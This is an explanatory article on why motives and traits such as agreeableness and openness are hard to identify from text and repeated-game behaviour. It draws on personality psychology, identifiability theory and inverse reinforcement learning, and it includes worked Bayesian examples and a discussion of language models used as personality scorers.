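# Why some personality traits are hard to identify from text and behaviour, and how actions mislead about motives

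## Traits, motives and the evidence used to infer them

Personality inference means estimating a person's lasting characteristics from what they have written, said or done. Psychologists have long used questionnaires and trained observers for this. In recent years researchers have also used large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. Given an essay, a chat or a game log, a model scores the person on several traits. The inference can fail because a trait leaves little evidence in the material, or because the evidence is plentiful but fits several explanations.

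Cooperation in a repeated game is the standard example of plentiful evidence that still leaves a motive unclear. Suppose a player meets the same partner for six rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Defecting earns more within the round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The player cooperates every time. She may be kind and want her partner to do well. She may be calculating, and expect her cooperation to keep the partner cooperating and so raise her own total. Or she may be cautious, and prefer a steady payoff to the risk of starting an unpredictable feud. All three motives fit the same log, and a longer log could distinguish them only if they predict different data, which is a question of identifiability. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (Zhang,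 Gai and colleagues, 2025) used language models to score people who had played such a game with five artificial partners. It suggests that this ambiguity about motives is one reason the models rated the players' agreeableness too low.

### The Big Five and their facets

The Big Five is the most widely used set of broad traits, and people differ by degree on each one. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Conscientiousness covers orderliness, persistence at work and reliability. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxiety, sadness, anger and other negative emotions. Agreeableness concerns how a person regards and treats other people. Openness covers interest in ideas, art and imagination.

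Each of these is broad enough to need dividing. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, revised one of the standard questionnaires and built it around three narrower traits, or facets, within each of the five. They also renamed openness "Open-Mindedness", because people outside psychology tend to hear "openness" as a word for sociability. Their facets for the two traits that give the most trouble in games are these:

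| Trait | Facet | What it covers | Related names in other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Intellectual curiosity | Interest in ideas, enjoyment of thinking | Ideas, Intellect |
| Openness | Creative imagination | Originality, inventiveness | Fantasy, Ingenuity |
| Openness | Aesthetic sensitivity | Valuing art and beauty | Aesthetics |
| Agreeableness | Compassion | Emotional concern for others' well-being | Altruism |
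| Agreeableness | Respectfulness | Regard for others' wishes and rights, restraint of aggression | Politeness, Compliance |
| Agreeableness | Trust | Favourable general beliefs about other people | Trust |

The facets of one trait do not always occur together. DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson (2007), in *Between Facets and Domains*, analysed 75 facet scales completed by 481 adults and found that each of the Big Five splits into two related halves. Openness has an intellectual half and an aesthetic, imaginative half, so a person can be high on the trait through a love of argument or a love of painting. Trust fitted agreeableness poorly in one of their two questionnaires, where its loading (the strength of its tie to a broad trait) was .43 on agreeableness and −.52 on neuroticism. A player who trusts a stranger may therefore do so more because she is unworried than because she is kind.

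HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five, draws the boundaries between traits differently. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020), a meta-analysis of 770 studies of games, quotes its definitions of two traits. Honesty-humility is the tendency to cooperate with people whom one could exploit without retaliation, and agreeableness is the tendency to go on cooperating with people who may be exploiting oneself. If the six-round cooperator's partner also cooperated throughout, her behaviour is not a clear sign of either trait, because her partner was not exploiting her and could have retaliated.

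### Trait, motive, strategy and risk aversion

Thielmann and colleagues adopt a definition of traits as "probabilistic descriptions of relatively stable patterns" of emotion, motivation, thought and behaviour in response to classes of situations. Under this definition, calling someone agreeable means predicting that, across different people and settings, she will act considerately more often than most others would. A single rude remark or favour therefore can't settle whether she is agreeable.

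A motive is what a person wants to achieve by a particular act, so it may explain only that act. For example, someone low in agreeableness can help a friend move house out of affection. An onlooker usually cannot see the motive. In *The Self-Report Method*, Paulhus and Vazire (2007) give the example of a person who sees someone steal a candy bar but cannot tell whether the thief wanted a thrill, wanted food or was making a political statement against corporations.

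A strategy is a rule for choosing moves, such as "cooperate for as long as the other side does". A player's aim can't be inferred from the rule alone, because a person who wants the partner to prosper and a person who wants the largest possible total for herself can both follow it. If the player in the six rounds was calculating, her behaviour was strategic cooperation, meaning that she cooperated because it would benefit her later.

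Risk aversion is a preference for a safer outcome over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. A risk-averse person takes a certain 10 euros over a coin toss for 22 euros or nothing, although the toss is worth 11 euros on average. People may have lasting differences in this preference, which would make it a trait separate from agreeableness. The explanations can also be true at the same time, as when a kind player notices that kindness also raises their own payoff.

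Agreeableness is hard to infer from cooperation partly because of how psychologists define it. Thielmann and colleagues use a definition of the Big Five version that refers to differences in the motivation to cooperate rather than act selfishly when resources are in dispute. Cooperation counts towards the trait only if it comes from that motivation, which a log of someone's actions doesn't record.

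Consistent behaviour in a game does not show what motivates a player, because a player who always calculates is as consistent as one who always cares about the other players. Thielmann and colleagues put the correlation between a person's behaviour in the same game on two occasions at around .70 to .80, and the correlation between different games at around .40. People therefore have stable habits in games, but a good part of that stability is specific to the particular game.

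### Text and game choices

Scorers mostly work from choices or from text, such as essays, social media posts, messages and transcripts. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates passive assessment, in which a model analyses existing writing, from active assessment, in which the model interviews the person and can steer the conversation towards the information needed. Existing text may lack relevant evidence because its writer chose the subject. For example, messages arranging a lunch are unlikely to show what the writer thinks of painting.

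Game choices come from a situation that the researcher designed, with known payoffs and the same options for every player. That makes players easy to compare, but the record is thin. Six choices between two options can form only 64 sequences, and everyone who cooperates throughout produces the same one. Four games recur in this research:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players decide independently whether to cooperate or defect. In one version each holds 10 points and may send them to the other, and the experimenter doubles whatever a player sends. If both send, each ends with 20. If neither does, each keeps 10. A player who sends alone ends with 0 and the partner with 30.
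- **Dictator game.** One player divides a sum between herself and a recipient, who has no say.
- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes a division. The other accepts it, or rejects it and leaves both with nothing.
- **Trust game.** One player sends part of her money to another, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the receiver decides how much to return.

A situation lets some traits show and not others. Psychologists use the term "affordance" for a feature of a situation that lets a trait or motive show in behaviour. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Thielmann and colleagues linked Big Five agreeableness to three affordances: the chance to exploit someone, the chance to return good or bad treatment, and dependence on another person under uncertainty. They linked openness to none of the affordances, so anything a researcher learns about a player's curiosity from such a game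 will probably come from the conversation around the moves.

### From evidence to a score

The oldest automatic method counts words. A program such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) calculates what share of a text falls into categories like first-person singular pronouns, and the researcher treats some categories as signs of a trait. The counting is objective, but Paulhus and Vazire point out that deciding which words indicate which trait still involves judgement.

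A trained model learns from examples instead of relying on this judgement. Researchers collect texts from people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire, and fit the model to predict their scores. The model can pick up patterns nobody thought to list. But it also learns to reproduce the questionnaire's faults, and it may do badly on kinds of text missing from the examples.

In zero-shot scoring, a researcher gives a general language model the material, a description of the traits and a request for scores, but no scored examples. (Adding a few makes it few-shot scoring.) The method is cheap and works on almost any material, but the model has no information about where the average person in this group falls on the scale. It may therefore rank people in roughly the right order and still score all of them too low. Li and colleagues report that Peters and colleagues had GPT-4, by now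 an old model, hold open-ended personality interviews, and that its scores correlated with standard measures at up to .443. At best, then, the two sets of scores share about a fifth of their variation between people (.443 squared).

### How researchers check a score

A researcher checks scores against a criterion, which is a measure of the same trait from another source. The criterion is usually the person's own answers to a questionnaire, and sometimes ratings by experts or by people who know the person. A good score should agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and much less with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). A scorer that gives every pleasant writer high marks for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion may have convergent validity, but it lacks discriminant validity.

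Correlation, written *r*, shows whether the scores rise and fall with the criterion across people. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the overall level. To measure distance from the criterion, Zhang and colleagues use the mean absolute error (MAE), and they use the mean signed error to show its direction. With *N* people, criterion scores $y_i$ and predicted scores $\hat{y}_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{mean signed error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

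A positive signed error means overestimation on average and a negative one means underestimation. These measures can disagree completely, as an invented example with five people and a five-point scale makes plain:

| | Criterion | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Person 2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Person 3 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Person 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Person 5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
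| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| **Mean signed error** | | +0.02 | −1.00 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

Scorer A looks accurate because its scores stay near the middle of the group, but they don't show who is more agreeable than whom. Scorer B ranks everyone perfectly but scores each person a full point too low. Adding 1 to every score would fix scorer B's error, but no such correction exists for scorer A.

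Scorer A's signed error is 0.02 because its overestimates (0.14) and underestimates (0.12) nearly cancel. Its absolute error, which adds the two, is 0.26. Zhang and colleagues therefore report overestimates and underestimates separately.

An absolute error is hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ. In Soto and John's student sample, agreeableness had a standard deviation of 0.62 on a five-point scale. If scores follow a bell curve, giving every student the group average produces a mean absolute error of about 0.8 standard deviations, or half a point, so a scorer with that error may have learned nothing from the text.

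### Why the criterion is fallible too

Self-report has strengths as a criterion because people have seen more of their own behaviour than anyone else has, including what they do alone, and only they have access to their thoughts. But Paulhus and Vazire list several ways in which the answers go wrong. Respondents may deliberately present themselves too favourably, or they may sincerely believe a flattering account of themselves. This does the most damage when people flatter themselves to different degrees, because those differences then look like differences in the trait. Paulhus and Vazire also advise against measuring the flattery and subtracting it statistically, since this usually removes valid information as well. They consider openness too complex to rate directly, and even after many questions it may never become a clear idea in the respondent's mind.

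Some people also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. This can inflate openness scores on the original Big Five Inventory, which Zhang and colleagues used in Chinese translation as their self-report criterion. According to Soto and John, agreeing raises the openness score on eight of the scale's items and lowers it on two. A respondent who leans one point towards "agree" on all ten therefore scores 0.6 points higher, whatever their actual openness. Soto and John balanced the items in their revision, which cancels the effect.

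People answer even a well-built questionnaire somewhat differently on different days. When 110 students retook the revised inventory after eight weeks, the correlation between their two scores was .76 for both openness and agreeableness, the lowest of the five traits. If the change between occasions is noise, even a perfect measure of the trait could correlate with a single questionnaire score at no more than the square root of .76, about .87. Part of any scorer's shortfall from a perfect correlation would then come from the questionnaire.

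Observers make other errors. Soto and John had friends, partners and other acquaintances rate 184 students, and compared these ratings with the students' own. Agreement was .69 for extraversion, .51 for agreeableness and .42 for openness. This order makes sense because other people can see sociability more easily than imagination. But the figures don't show who is right when a student and a friend disagree. The textbook chapter *Personality Data* gives Funder's Second Law, which is that there are no perfect indicators of personality, only clues, and the clues are always ambiguous. It adds that discarding a source because it might mislead would be a mistake.

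Expert raters who work from the same game log as the scorer are independent of the player's self-image, but they see the same six cooperative moves. If they and the model both interpret cooperation as kindness, they will agree with each other and may both be wrong. A questionnaire avoids this problem because its answers come from outside the game, but it measures the trait, not the motive. An agreeable player can score high on a sound questionnaire and still have cooperated in round four because she expected to gain from it.

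## When different explanations predict the same behaviour

Whether a longer log could reveal a player's motive depends on identifiability, which statisticians define precisely. Suppose a model contains an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as a player's motive or level of agreeableness. For each value of $\theta$, the model gives a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over the data that could turn up. The quantity is identifiable if different values always give different distributions:

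$$\theta_1 \neq \theta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\theta_1} \neq P_{\theta_2}$$

The definition concerns distributions, not single logs. Two players who cooperate in 90% and 60% of rounds may both cooperate six times in a row, but their longer logs will differ. If both would cooperate in 90% of rounds whatever had happened before, you couldn't tell them apart from any log of that game, however long. The distributions depend on the situation as well as the player, so the same motive can be unidentifiable in one game and identifiable in another.

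An assessor may not need $\theta$ itself. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for this, which they developed for programs that infer goals from behaviour. Write $f(\theta)$ for what unlimited data would reveal and $g(\theta)$ for what the assessor wants to know. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of values,

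$$f(\theta_1) = f(\theta_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\theta_1) = g(\theta_2)$$

A long log shows how often the player cooperates, which is enough to predict her next ordinary round. It may not be enough to report her agreeableness, because that requires knowing why she cooperated.

### What more data can and cannot fix

If a motive is not identifiable, more of the same data will never reveal it. The assessor has to change the situation, collect another kind of data or add an assumption.

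If a motive is weakly identified, more data help, but slowly. Suppose kind players cooperate in 90% of rounds and calculating players in 88%. An assessor watching a kind player would need about 1,500 rounds, on average, before the evidence favoured kindness by 20 to 1. If calculating players cooperated in only 60% of rounds, about 13 rounds would be enough. A six-round assessment is too short to reliably tell the 90% players from the 88% players, even though the motive is identifiable in principle.

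Biased scoring is a separate problem. The data may be good, but the scorer starts with wrong assumptions about the group or is wrong about how each kind of person behaves. More data may not fix this either, so the scorer's assumptions need to be corrected.

This matters for the finding by Zhang and colleagues that language models rated players' agreeableness too low. Ambiguity pulls a careful scorer's estimates towards the group average, since the scorer has little reason to move anyone far from it. But it does not lower the average. If the scorer's starting probabilities and its model of behaviour are both correct, its estimates (taken as expected values) average out to the true group mean:

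$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}(\theta \mid \text{data})\,\big] = \mathbb{E}(\theta)$$

So a consistent underestimate across a large group needs a further cause. For example, the scorer may start from too low an estimate or overestimate how common strategic cooperation is.

### Three types of player with the same log

Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is agreeable, strategic or risk-averse, and an assessor initially considers the three types equally likely. In ordinary rounds, each type cooperates with probability 0.9, though for different reasons.

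The player cooperates in five ordinary rounds. Each type had the same chance of doing this, $0.9^5$ or about 0.59, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities where they were:

$$P(\text{agreeable} \mid \text{five cooperations}) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 0.9^5}{\tfrac13 \times 0.9^5 + \tfrac13 \times 0.9^5 + \tfrac13 \times 0.9^5} = \frac13$$

Five hundred ordinary rounds would give the same answer.

Now suppose there is one more round, and the player knows it is the last. The strategic player has no later rounds to protect. The risk-averse player no longer has a feud to fear, and in the version of the game where each player holds 10 points, keeping them guarantees at least 10 while sending them could leave her with nothing. So let the probabilities of cooperating be 0.9 for the agreeable type and 0.1 for each of the others. A single cooperative move then gives

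$$P(\text{agreeable} \mid \text{final cooperation}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 0.82$$

| What the assessor has seen | Agreeable | Strategic | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Five cooperations in ordinary rounds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Those five, then cooperation in the final round | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Those five, then defection in the final round | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

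Five hundred moves in rounds where all three explanations predict the same behaviour could not separate kindness from the other two, but one move in a round where kindness predicts something different can. Strategy and risk aversion still remain equally likely in every row, because these two types behave alike in both kinds of round.

The figure of 0.82 also depends on the assumptions. If only one player in ten were agreeable and the rest were split equally between the other two types, cooperation in the final round would raise the probability of "agreeable" to just 0.5. If the types were equally common but strategic players doubted that the round was really the last, and so cooperated half the time, the probability would be 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. To interpret the final move, an assessor therefore has to know what the player believed about the end of the game.

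### When the tendencies come in degrees

Real players don't come in pure types. A person can be fairly kind, somewhat calculating and a little cautious, and a more realistic model gives each tendency a strength. Let $a$, $s$ and $r$ stand for the strengths of agreeableness, strategic thinking and risk aversion. Suppose the log-odds of cooperating, which is the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting, is a weighted sum of them:

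$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_a a + w_s s + w_r r$$

The weights $w$ describe the task. If all three are 1 in an ordinary round, then even unlimited ordinary rounds reveal only the total $a + s + r$. In the final round strategic thinking has nothing to work on, so its weight is 0, and caution favours keeping the points, so its weight is −1. The final round then reveals $a - r$. Four invented players show how far this gets an assessor:

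| Player | $a$ | $s$ | $r$ | Cooperates in ordinary rounds | Cooperates in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely kind | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Purely calculating | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| A mixture of all three | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 90% | 62% |
| Mostly calculating, a little kind | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0 | 90% | 62% |

All four players behave the same way in ordinary rounds. The final round separates the kind player and the calculating player from the other two, who still behave alike even though one is twice as agreeable as the other. The two tasks give only two equations for three unknowns. A third task, such as a gamble that the player takes alone, would determine all three if its weights were not just a combination of the weights in the first two. This assumes that the assessor knows the weights and that the player's tendencies stay the same across tasks.

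Enough equations may still not separate two tendencies in practice if the tasks are too similar. For example, one game might reveal $a + s$ and another $a + 1.1s$, where $a$ is how kind the player is and $s$ is how calculating. If the true values are 2.2 and 2.3, then $s = 1$ and $a = 1.2$, so the player is about equally kind and calculating. If the assessor estimates the second value as 2.4 instead, then $s = 2$ and $a = 0.2$, and the player looks almost entirely calculating. That error corresponds to a change in the rate of cooperation from 90.9% to 91.7%, which would be ordinary sampling noise even with 1,300 rounds of observation. This is weak identification again, and it happens because the results of the two games depend on the two tendencies in nearly the same way.

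### How much a single act reveals

The diagnosticity of an observation is how much it shifts the odds between two explanations. The likelihood ratio measures it:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{explanation 1})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{explanation 2})}$$

Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. In the three-type example, cooperating in an ordinary round has a ratio of 1 between any two types, while cooperating in the final round has a ratio of 9 in favour of the agreeable type over the strategic type. The ratio also applies to traits that barely affect what people write. If curious and incurious people word a message about lunch in much the same way, the message has a ratio close to 1 for openness, and a hundred such messages may add very little.

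An act can be stronger or weaker evidence about a trait than its opposite. Suppose agreeable people cooperate with probability 0.9 and disagreeable people with probability 0.6. Cooperating once is then weak evidence of agreeableness, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, because disagreeable people also cooperate more often than not. Defecting once is stronger evidence of disagreeableness, with a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4. Five acts of cooperation raise the odds that someone is agreeable by a factor of about 7.6, and a single defection reduces that factor to about 1.9.

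The stronger evidence can also mislead. An agreeable player in this example defects in one round out of ten, and each defection cuts the odds that she is agreeable by a factor of four. The rounds in which she cooperates outweigh this in a long game, but may not in a game of six rounds.

The social psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in the 1980s that people forming impressions of others give more weight to behaviour that is more diagnostic, meaning that it better distinguishes between possible traits. They argued that an observer learns more from a dishonest act than from an honest one, because dishonest people often behave honestly but honest people seldom steal. For ability, they expected an observer to learn more from an outstanding performance than from a failure, because a capable person can fail for many reasons but an incapable person can hardly perform that well.

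Good behaviour is sometimes stronger evidence of a trait than bad behaviour. If an act of help is so demanding that only 40% of agreeable people and 10% of disagreeable people would do it, agreeable people are 4 times as likely to help, while disagreeable people are only 1.5 times as likely to refuse. An act is stronger evidence of a trait when fewer people who lack the trait would do it.

### Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences

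The doubt about whether the final round is really final is an example of a general problem that economists have studied. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that people's choices under uncertainty may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and beliefs. His example is the ultimatum game, in which proposers often offer an even split. Experimental economists had taken these offers as evidence of a preference for fairness.

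Manski assumes that each proposer maximises expected utility, that is, the average value of an offer weighted by the proposer's own beliefs about acceptance. Selfish proposers value only their own payoff. Fair-minded proposers value the product of the two payoffs, which falls to zero if either player gets nothing. Each kind may hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With 100 euros to divide, the best offers are these:

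| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for no money to 100% for half | 25 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% for no money to 100% for half | 50 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% for no money to 100% for the whole sum | 50 | 67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. A selfish proposer with the first belief does best by offering 25, because a 75% chance of keeping 75 is worth 56 euros on average, more than a certain 50. With the third belief, an offer of 25 yields 19 euros on average and an offer of 50 yields 25, so even a purely selfish proposer with this belief splits the money evenly. If the six types are equally common, fair-minded and selfish proposers are equally likely to make an even offer, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The rarer offers of 25 and 67 would reveal the proposer's preference.

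Economists have often solved this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski considers that implausible as a general rule, because people face the same difficulties in learning about the world as the researchers who study them. Survey data partly support his caution. In one American survey, men in the labour force estimated their chance of a burglary in the coming year at 16% on average, but only 5% of the men in the following year's sample reported one. Their estimates for losing a job were much closer, averaging 15% against a reported 18%.

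Manski recommends asking people for their beliefs as probabilities. This helps if the answers faithfully describe what people think, even if those beliefs are wrong. He cites an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter, who asked players of a two-person game what they expected their opponents to do and used a payment rule that rewards honest answers. In the table above, knowing that a proposer held the first or third belief would be enough to tell a selfish proposer from a fair-minded one. It would not help with the second belief, because both kinds then offer 50. Manski also warns that combining choices with stated beliefs still requires assumptions about preferences that nobody can test with those data.

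A personality assessor can't easily interpret a cooperative move without knowing what the player expected from the partner. A player who was sure her partner would retaliate if she didn't cooperate had a selfish reason to do so, which makes cooperation better evidence of kindness when the player expected no retaliation.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a more formal version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out the reward function from the behaviour. A reward function is a precise way of writing down what an agent wants, although it is not a personality trait, so theorems about inferring reward functions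 show what can go wrong when someone infers motives from actions.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. In the simplest case they assume a finite number of states, full knowledge of the policy and an agent who behaves perfectly. The reward $R$ depends only on the state. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed actions and $P_a$ the matrix for an alternative action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when

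$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state by following the policy. The inequality therefore means that no other action would lead, on average, to better states. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the inequality from the standard equations for optimal behaviour.

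Many reward functions satisfy the inequality, including one that is zero everywhere, as Martin points out in a lecture on the method. If nothing matters to the agent, every action is equally good, so the observed policy is optimal. Six cooperative moves would therefore fit a player who did not care how the game went.

Ng and Russell deal with this by choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule produces a usable answer, but the data support the rejected reward functions just as well. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli write in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that, for this reason, many theoretical studies now estimate the whole set of reward functions that fit the data. A personality assessor could similarly report every motive that remains plausible, instead of only the one a rule of thumb selects.

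### Present rewards and future rewards

Noise in behaviour can help distinguish between explanations. An agent who didn't care about anything would cooperate about half the time, so a 90% rate of cooperation rules out complete indifference. In the maximum-entropy setting of *Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning*, agents value randomness in their actions as well as reward, and constant rewards similarly cannot account for all behaviour.

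Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use an agent of this kind. It chooses better actions more often but every action sometimes, and a known number $\lambda$ sets the amount of randomness. Suppose an observer knows the transition probabilities $T$, the discount factor and the exact probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ at all, assigning a long-run value to each state, there is exactly one reward function that produces both the observed policy and those values:

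$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

So the observed behaviour puts no limit on $v$, because an action can be attractive for what it brings now or for the state it leads to, and the policy reflects only the two together.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what this means. Let the players be either on good terms or in a feud, and suppose that cooperating keeps them on good terms while defecting starts a feud. Set $\lambda = 1$. For a player who cooperates 90% of the time while on good terms,

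$$\underbrace{f(\text{good}, C) - f(\text{good}, D)}_{\text{preference for cooperating now}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,[v(\text{good}) - v(\text{feud})]}_{\text{value of staying on good terms}} = \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

A kind player and a strategic player can both fit the log perfectly. The kind player might have 2.2 for the first part and 0 for the second. The strategic player might have −1 for the first part, because defecting is better for them now, and 3.2 for the second.

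Cao and colleagues observe that many existing methods implicitly treat the agent as short-sighted, which amounts to giving every state the same long-run value. People and language models make the same assumption when they attribute each cooperative move entirely to kindness and ignore what the agent might gain from it later.

They restore identifiability by observing the same rewards in two different settings. If two agents share a reward function but their discount factors or the transition probabilities they face differ enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant, since adding the same number to every reward never changes behaviour. In the example, an agent who ignored the future would reveal the first part of the sum directly, and subtracting it from 2.2 would give the second part.

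A player in a known final round is in that position, since she has no future to consider. Cao and colleagues prove separately that, in games that end at a fixed time, an observer can identify the reward from how behaviour changes as the end approaches. For this to work, the reward must stay the same from round to round, and the observer must know what the end itself is worth. The player must also be able to reach every state, and her actions must lead to enough different patterns of states.

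In practice, estimating how a player behaves in final rounds takes many games, because each game has only one. Cao and colleagues also note that the two settings have to differ substantially, or small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the reward, as they did with the two similar games above.

### When the agent may not be rational

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that converts any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner converts that reward function into that policy. The proof takes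 one line, because a planner that produces $\pi$ for every reward function meets this condition.

A player's cooperation can be explained in several ways, some of them strange. She may want her partner to do well and be competent at planning for that. She may want her partner to do badly but always choose the worst possible way to make that happen. Or she may want nothing and cooperate out of habit.

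Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the strange ones, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so "wants good and plans well" and "wants bad and plans backwards" are about equally simple. The account on which she wants nothing and follows a fixed habit is among the simplest. These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account most people would accept is more complicated than these, but this is a conjecture with only informal support.

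Unlike in the setting of Cao and colleagues, observing behaviour in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because a strange enough planner can fit the behaviour in all of them. A normative assumption makes it possible to choose between explanations. By this, Armstrong and Mindermann mean an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone cannot provide. They infer that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree in their judgements of one another.

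The theorem matters more for ordinary mistakes than for explanations an assessor is unlikely to accept, such as that a cooperative player is a saboteur who plans backwards. A player who misunderstood the payoffs may cooperate in every round while trying to earn as much as possible for herself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that many methods treat errors as random noise, so a repeated error distorts their inferences. Testing whether the player understood the rules would resolve this case only if the assessor also assumes that people who understand the rules act on them.

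### Whether the answer carries over to other situations

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the assessor will use the result. Skalse and colleagues analyse this for many kinds of data, assuming a finite and fully observable environment, unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise. If the agent always acts optimally and the observer knows every optimal action in every state, the observer can narrow the possible reward functions down to those that make exactly the same actions optimal. That is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but often not enough to predict what the agent would do in a different one.

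A noisily rational agent, which chooses an action more often the better it is, reveals more about its reward. An observer still can't detect two kinds of change to that reward. The first, potential shaping, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. This moves reward between the present and the future without affecting choices, much like the split between kindness and strategy above. The second moves reward between the possible results of a single action without changing the average reward.

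Suppose two players each have a partner who returns cooperation half the time. The first player values mutual cooperation at 10 and being exploited at 10, because she doesn't mind exploitation. The second values them at 20 and 0. Cooperating is worth 10 on average to both, so they behave identically if they also value defecting equally. With a new partner who returns cooperation 90% of the time, cooperating is still worth 10 to the first player but 18 to the second.

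Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some actions have different transition probabilities in two environments, a reward function that fits the behaviour in the first can give those actions any expected reward in the second. This holds only if the reward can depend on an action's outcome, not just on the state and the action. People do care about outcomes, so a reward of this kind seems the better model for a player who may or may not mind being exploited.

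Comparisons are more informative than actions in this framework. Suppose a person repeatedly judges which of two short sequences of events is better, and makes more mistakes when they are close in value. If she can compare any two possible sequences, her judgements determine the reward of everything that can happen. Her mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how much better one sequence is than another. If she never made any, her judgements would reveal only the order. In Skalse and colleagues' model, for instance, with the noise parameter set to 1, choosing one sequence 73% of the time means that it is better by 1 unit.

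Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some reward functions that the other leaves open. But they find that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single fixed environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments instead. This finding and the modest correlation between games that Thielmann and colleagues reported both suggest that researchers assessing personality would learn more from a second game with different incentives than from a longer record of the first.

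## What text reveals about openness and the other traits

A second situation helps an assessor only if the person's behaviour in it reflects the trait and is available to the assessor. Text often meets neither condition. Some studies of language models report that openness is hard to infer from text, while others rank it among the easier traits. Tracing the steps from a person's trait to a reader's judgement of it helps explain how both findings can be right.

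### How a trait reaches a reader

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder proposed the Realistic Accuracy Model, which explains how one person can judge another's personality correctly. The person must do something relevant to the trait. That behaviour must be available to the judge, the judge must detect it, and the judge must use it correctly. Funder combines the four steps by multiplication:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{relevance} \times \text{availability} \times \text{detection} \times \text{utilisation}$$

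If each of the four steps preserved 80% of the information, about 41% would reach the final judgement. A single step that preserved none would make the judgement worthless, however well the others worked. The judge can be a person or a program, and which step loses the most information depends on the trait and the material. For example, a social media post, a diary, an interview about a stressful event and a negotiation over a used car differ in how well they reveal openness and agreeableness.

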